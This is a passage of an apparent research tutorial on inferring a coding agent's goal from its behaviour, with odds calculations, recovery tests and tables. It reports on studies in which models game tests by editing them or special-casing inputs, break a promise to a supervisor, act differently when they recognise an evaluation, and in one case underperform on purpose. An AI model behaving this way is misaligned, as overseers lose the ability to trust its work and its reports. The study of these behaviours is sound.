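If the goal is working code, a fix attempt is worth its chance of success, while editing and stopping are worth 0. If the goal is passing tests, a fix attempt is worth the same, since a correct function also passes, but editing is worth 1 because it always makes the tests pass. Stopping is still worth 0.

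The observer assumes that the agent's fixes succeed 90% of the time. An agent that wants working code then edits with probability 1/(exp(2.7) + 2), or 0.059. One that wants passing tests edits with probability exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(2.7) + 1), or 0.56. Each edit therefore favours the goal of passing tests by 9.4 to 1, and five edits favour it by about 74,000 to 1. Several checks can show how much that figure depends on the observer's assumptions.

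### Recovering the goals of simulated agents

An observer can start by running the method on simulated agents whose goals are known. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes two versions of this test for psychologists. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates choices with known values of β and other parameters, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. In model recovery, the researcher simulates choices from several models, fits every model to each set, and counts how often the model that generated the choices fits best. A table of these counts is called a confusion matrix.

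In one of their examples, simulated learners choose 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. Estimates of β were most accurate for true values between 1 and 10. Above that range, different values produce almost the same behaviour. Some of their models were also hard to tell apart when β could be close to zero, but this became much easier when the researchers raised every β by 1. They therefore recommend simulating agents with the range of values found in the real data. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* follows this advice. The right model fitted best in 104 of 120 datasets simulated from one model and in 101 of 120 from another.

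The coding case is simple enough to calculate the confusion matrix exactly. The observer sees five choices and reports whichever goal makes them more likely, which is "passing tests" after two or more edits.

| Simulated agent | Reported as "working code" | Reported as "passing tests" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants working code, fits the observer's assumptions | 97% | 3% |
| Wants passing tests, fits the observer's assumptions | 12% | 88% |
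| Wants working code, fixes 10% of bugs, never considers stopping | 29% | 71% |
| Wants passing tests, fixes 10% of bugs, never considers stopping | 0% | 100% |

The method does well on agents that fit its assumptions, but Wilson and Collins warn that such a test is a best case. Among agents with flaws that want working code, the method mistakes 71% for agents that want passing tests when it uses five tasks, and 92% when it uses 20.

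The observer also needs to use the table to work out how often each reported goal is correct. If flawed agents are equally likely to have either goal, a report of "passing tests" is right only 59% of the time, even though the method identifies almost every agent that has this goal. Wilson and Collins found a similar gap in the slot-machine example. Their method always recognised agents that chose at random, but when the random model fitted best, the agent had actually chosen at random only 54% of the time.

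Recovery tests can show that a method would fail on agents with a particular flaw, but not whether the real agent has that flaw. They also don't cover flaws the researcher didn't think to simulate.

### Checking what the fitted model leaves unexplained

Odds of 74,000 to 1 show only that one goal predicts the edits much better than the other. Under the observer's assumptions, an agent that wants the tests to pass attempts a fix 41% of the time and edits all five tests only 5% of the time. Even the favored goal therefore predicts this record poorly, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions.

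Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the fitted model to see whether it reproduces the main patterns in the data. They describe a task from Palminteri and colleagues in which the better of two options becomes the worse one partway through. A model that only repeats its past choices fitted a simulated learner's record better than a model that responds to rewards. But in simulation, the repeating model could not reproduce the learner's switch to the other option.

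The observer should also check whether the unexplained choices cluster in certain situations. In another of Wilson and Collins's simulations, learners were biased towards the option on one side. A model without a term for this bias treated it as noise and estimated both β and the speed of learning poorly. Adding the term made both estimates much more accurate.

Real coding agents can behave very differently in different situations. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. A model could pass only by violating the specification, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognises the test's input. When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects but on only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. Fitting a single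 β to both sets would hide this difference, but fitting one to each set would not explain its cause, because the model also had different tools and instructions in each set.

Rerunning the same task helps show which choices recur and which are due to chance. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample, so a single answer would have been a poor guide to the model's views. If the coding agent edits the test in all 30 reruns of three tasks but in only ten reruns of the other two, neither goal explains the pattern with a single β. The observer should then look for something the three tasks share, such as a test that contradicts the specification.

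Reruns cannot rule out a misunderstanding, though, because the agent may misread the instruction every time.

### Refitting with other assumptions

The observer can next replace its assumptions one at a time, using measurements where possible. To measure the agent's ability, it can give the agent similar bugs with tests that the agent cannot edit. Suppose the agent fixes 10% of them. Attempting a fix is then worth little under either goal, and even an agent that wants working code edits the tests 30% of the time, because none of its options is worth much. Each edit now favours the goal of passing tests over the goal of working code by only 3.0 to 1.

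If the agent never considered stopping, the odds fall to 2.2 to 1. Or the agent may want to deliver whatever the company asked for, but have read the instruction as asking for passing tests. Editing is then also worth 1 to this agent, so the agent behaves exactly like one that wants passing tests for their own sake, and the odds are 1 to 1.

| Assumption | One edit, β = 1 | One edit, β = 3 | One edit, β = 10 | Five edits, β = 3 |
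|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of fixes succeed, agent considers stopping | 2.0 | 9.4 | 5,900 | 74,000 |
| 10% of fixes succeed, agent considers stopping | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 240 |
| 10% of fixes succeed, agent never considers stopping | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 52 |
| Agent thinks the company asked for passing tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are the odds in favour of passing tests as the agent's goal. The choice of β changes them enormously if the observer assumes a 90% success rate, because a reliable agent that wants working code would almost never pass up a 90% chance of a fix. With the measured rate of 10%, β matters much less, so measuring the agent's ability also reduces the harm from a badly chosen β.

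Another option is to fit β separately for each goal, as MacDermott and colleagues do. If β can't be negative, the best fit to five edits under the goal of working code is β = 0, which gives each edit a probability of one third when there are three options. Under the goal of passing tests, the best β is infinite and each edit has a probability of 1. The odds are then 3 to 1 per edit in favor of passing tests, whatever the chance of a successful fix. But an agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, so this comparison no longer tests whether it wants working code.

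An observer who can't decide between the assumptions can weight them, as in the example of the reversed controls. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an agent that never considers stopping misread the instruction in this way. The odds after five edits are then 4.6 to 1 instead of 52 to 1, and further edits cannot raise them above 5 to 1.

Refitting shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not which of them are true. Adding more belief models can also make almost any behaviour look sensible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a gpt-oss-20b agent's moves in a grid world with both the real grid and a map reconstructed from the agent's activations. The moves fitted the reconstructed map better, but only when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and its goal instead of one. Part of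 the better fit is probably automatic, because a longer list of positions makes more moves count as good.

### Changing an option or an instruction

The observer can change the situation to find out whether the agent misread the instruction. The table shows how often three agents would edit the test after various changes, with β set to 3. Before any change, each agent fixes 10% of bugs and does not consider stopping.

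| Change | Wants working code | Wants passing tests | Wants to do what the company asked, but misread the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 94% | 94% |
| Point out that it can stop | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Give it bugs that it can fix 90% of the time | 6% | 57% | 57% |
| Explain that the company wants working code, even if tests fail | 43% | 94% | 43% |

Easier bugs separate the first two agents well, but only the new explanation separates the last two. If the agent edits two of the next five tests after the explanation, those choices favour working code as the goal by about 160 to 1. If it edits all five, they favour passing tests by 52 to 1, and a misreading becomes a much less plausible reason for the edits. Changes that should make no difference, such as the rotated and reflected grids described earlier, are also useful.

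Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on the puzzles with contradictory tests. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but the request to pass the tests does not alone explain the cheating. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed it, which weakens the explanation that GPT-5 had simply misunderstood the task.

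The strictest prompt also changed several things at once, telling the models to stop and explain any faulty tests and not to tailor their code to them. A model that wanted to pass the tests but obeyed explicit rules would also have cheated less. The same problem affects a later result. In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that one sentence forbidding code tailored to the tests cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 of 60 impossible tasks to one. A reworded prompt meant to test for a misunderstanding should explain what the user wants without forbidding the behaviour.

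A model is less likely to have misunderstood its instructions when researchers have checked the wording in advance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified tests or scoring code to get higher scores, even though METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the options on the software tasks with contradictory tests. They told the models to request human help if they found an error in the task, and making the request ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

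If adding the option to ask for help left the relative odds of GPT-5's other options unchanged, as the softmax assumes, then GPT-5 asked for help 83% of the time and was about nine times as likely to do so as to cheat. That would be surprising if its only goal were to pass the tests, since asking for help does not pass them. However, the researchers had told GPT-5 when to use the new option, so it may have been following that instruction.

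Removing an option tests whether the agent finds another way to reach the same goal. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models that mainly cheated by editing them, such as Claude Opus 4.1, cheated much less. The models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises the test. If the coding agent switched to such a method, that would be better evidence than another edit that its goal is to pass the tests.

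### Changing a belief

An agent's beliefs are harder to change than its instructions, because it may not believe what a prompt tells it. It may also recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that IRL's usual guarantees no longer apply when an agent can recognise an evaluation and the observer sees only a limited amount of behaviour.

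Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by training beliefs into models. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They generated thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents describing what one of these parties preferred, such as a certain style of code. They then trained the model on the documents and observed which style it used.

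They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, which is a recovery test with real models instead of simulated ones. The method failed because the models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

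The revised method gives two parties opposite preferences and trains a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies shows which party the model follows. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models.

The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job.

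| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a two-option softmax, swapping the beliefs changes β times the value difference by 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. An observer who saw it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty might have concluded that it valued honesty for its own sake.

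Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests had a similar effect. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that another model trained this way shifted far less, which matched its developers' view of how thoroughly it had learned to cheat.

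The observer could run a similar experiment on the coding agent by training one copy to believe that the company wants working code while its grader rewards passing tests, and another copy to believe the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, the observer would know that the agent edited tests to score well with the grader, not because it valued editing them for its own sake.

The team's follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, lists several weaknesses. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it for some further purpose. Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers have not broadly compared the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks. In one experiment, they tried to teach a model that developers would make it forget things if it scored too well on a test. The model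 sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well. An observer who saw only the score might have wrongly concluded that the model wanted to avoid being changed.

### What to report

A report of an inferred goal should list the candidate goals, the options the observer thinks the agent considered, the agent's assumed or measured beliefs and abilities, and the value of β. It should also show how the conclusion changes when each of these varies. Wilson and Collins also recommend publishing the recovery tests, data and code so that other researchers can try their own assumptions.

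A report on the coding agent, written before any change to the instruction, could read as follows. The candidate goals were working code and passing tests. The agent fixed 10% of similar bugs in a separate test and showed no sign of having considered stopping. For β between 1 and 10, its five edits favour passing tests by odds of between 7.5:1 and 710:1. If it did consider stopping, the odds at β = 3 rise from 52:1 to 240:1. If it thought the company had asked for passing tests, the edits favour neither goal.
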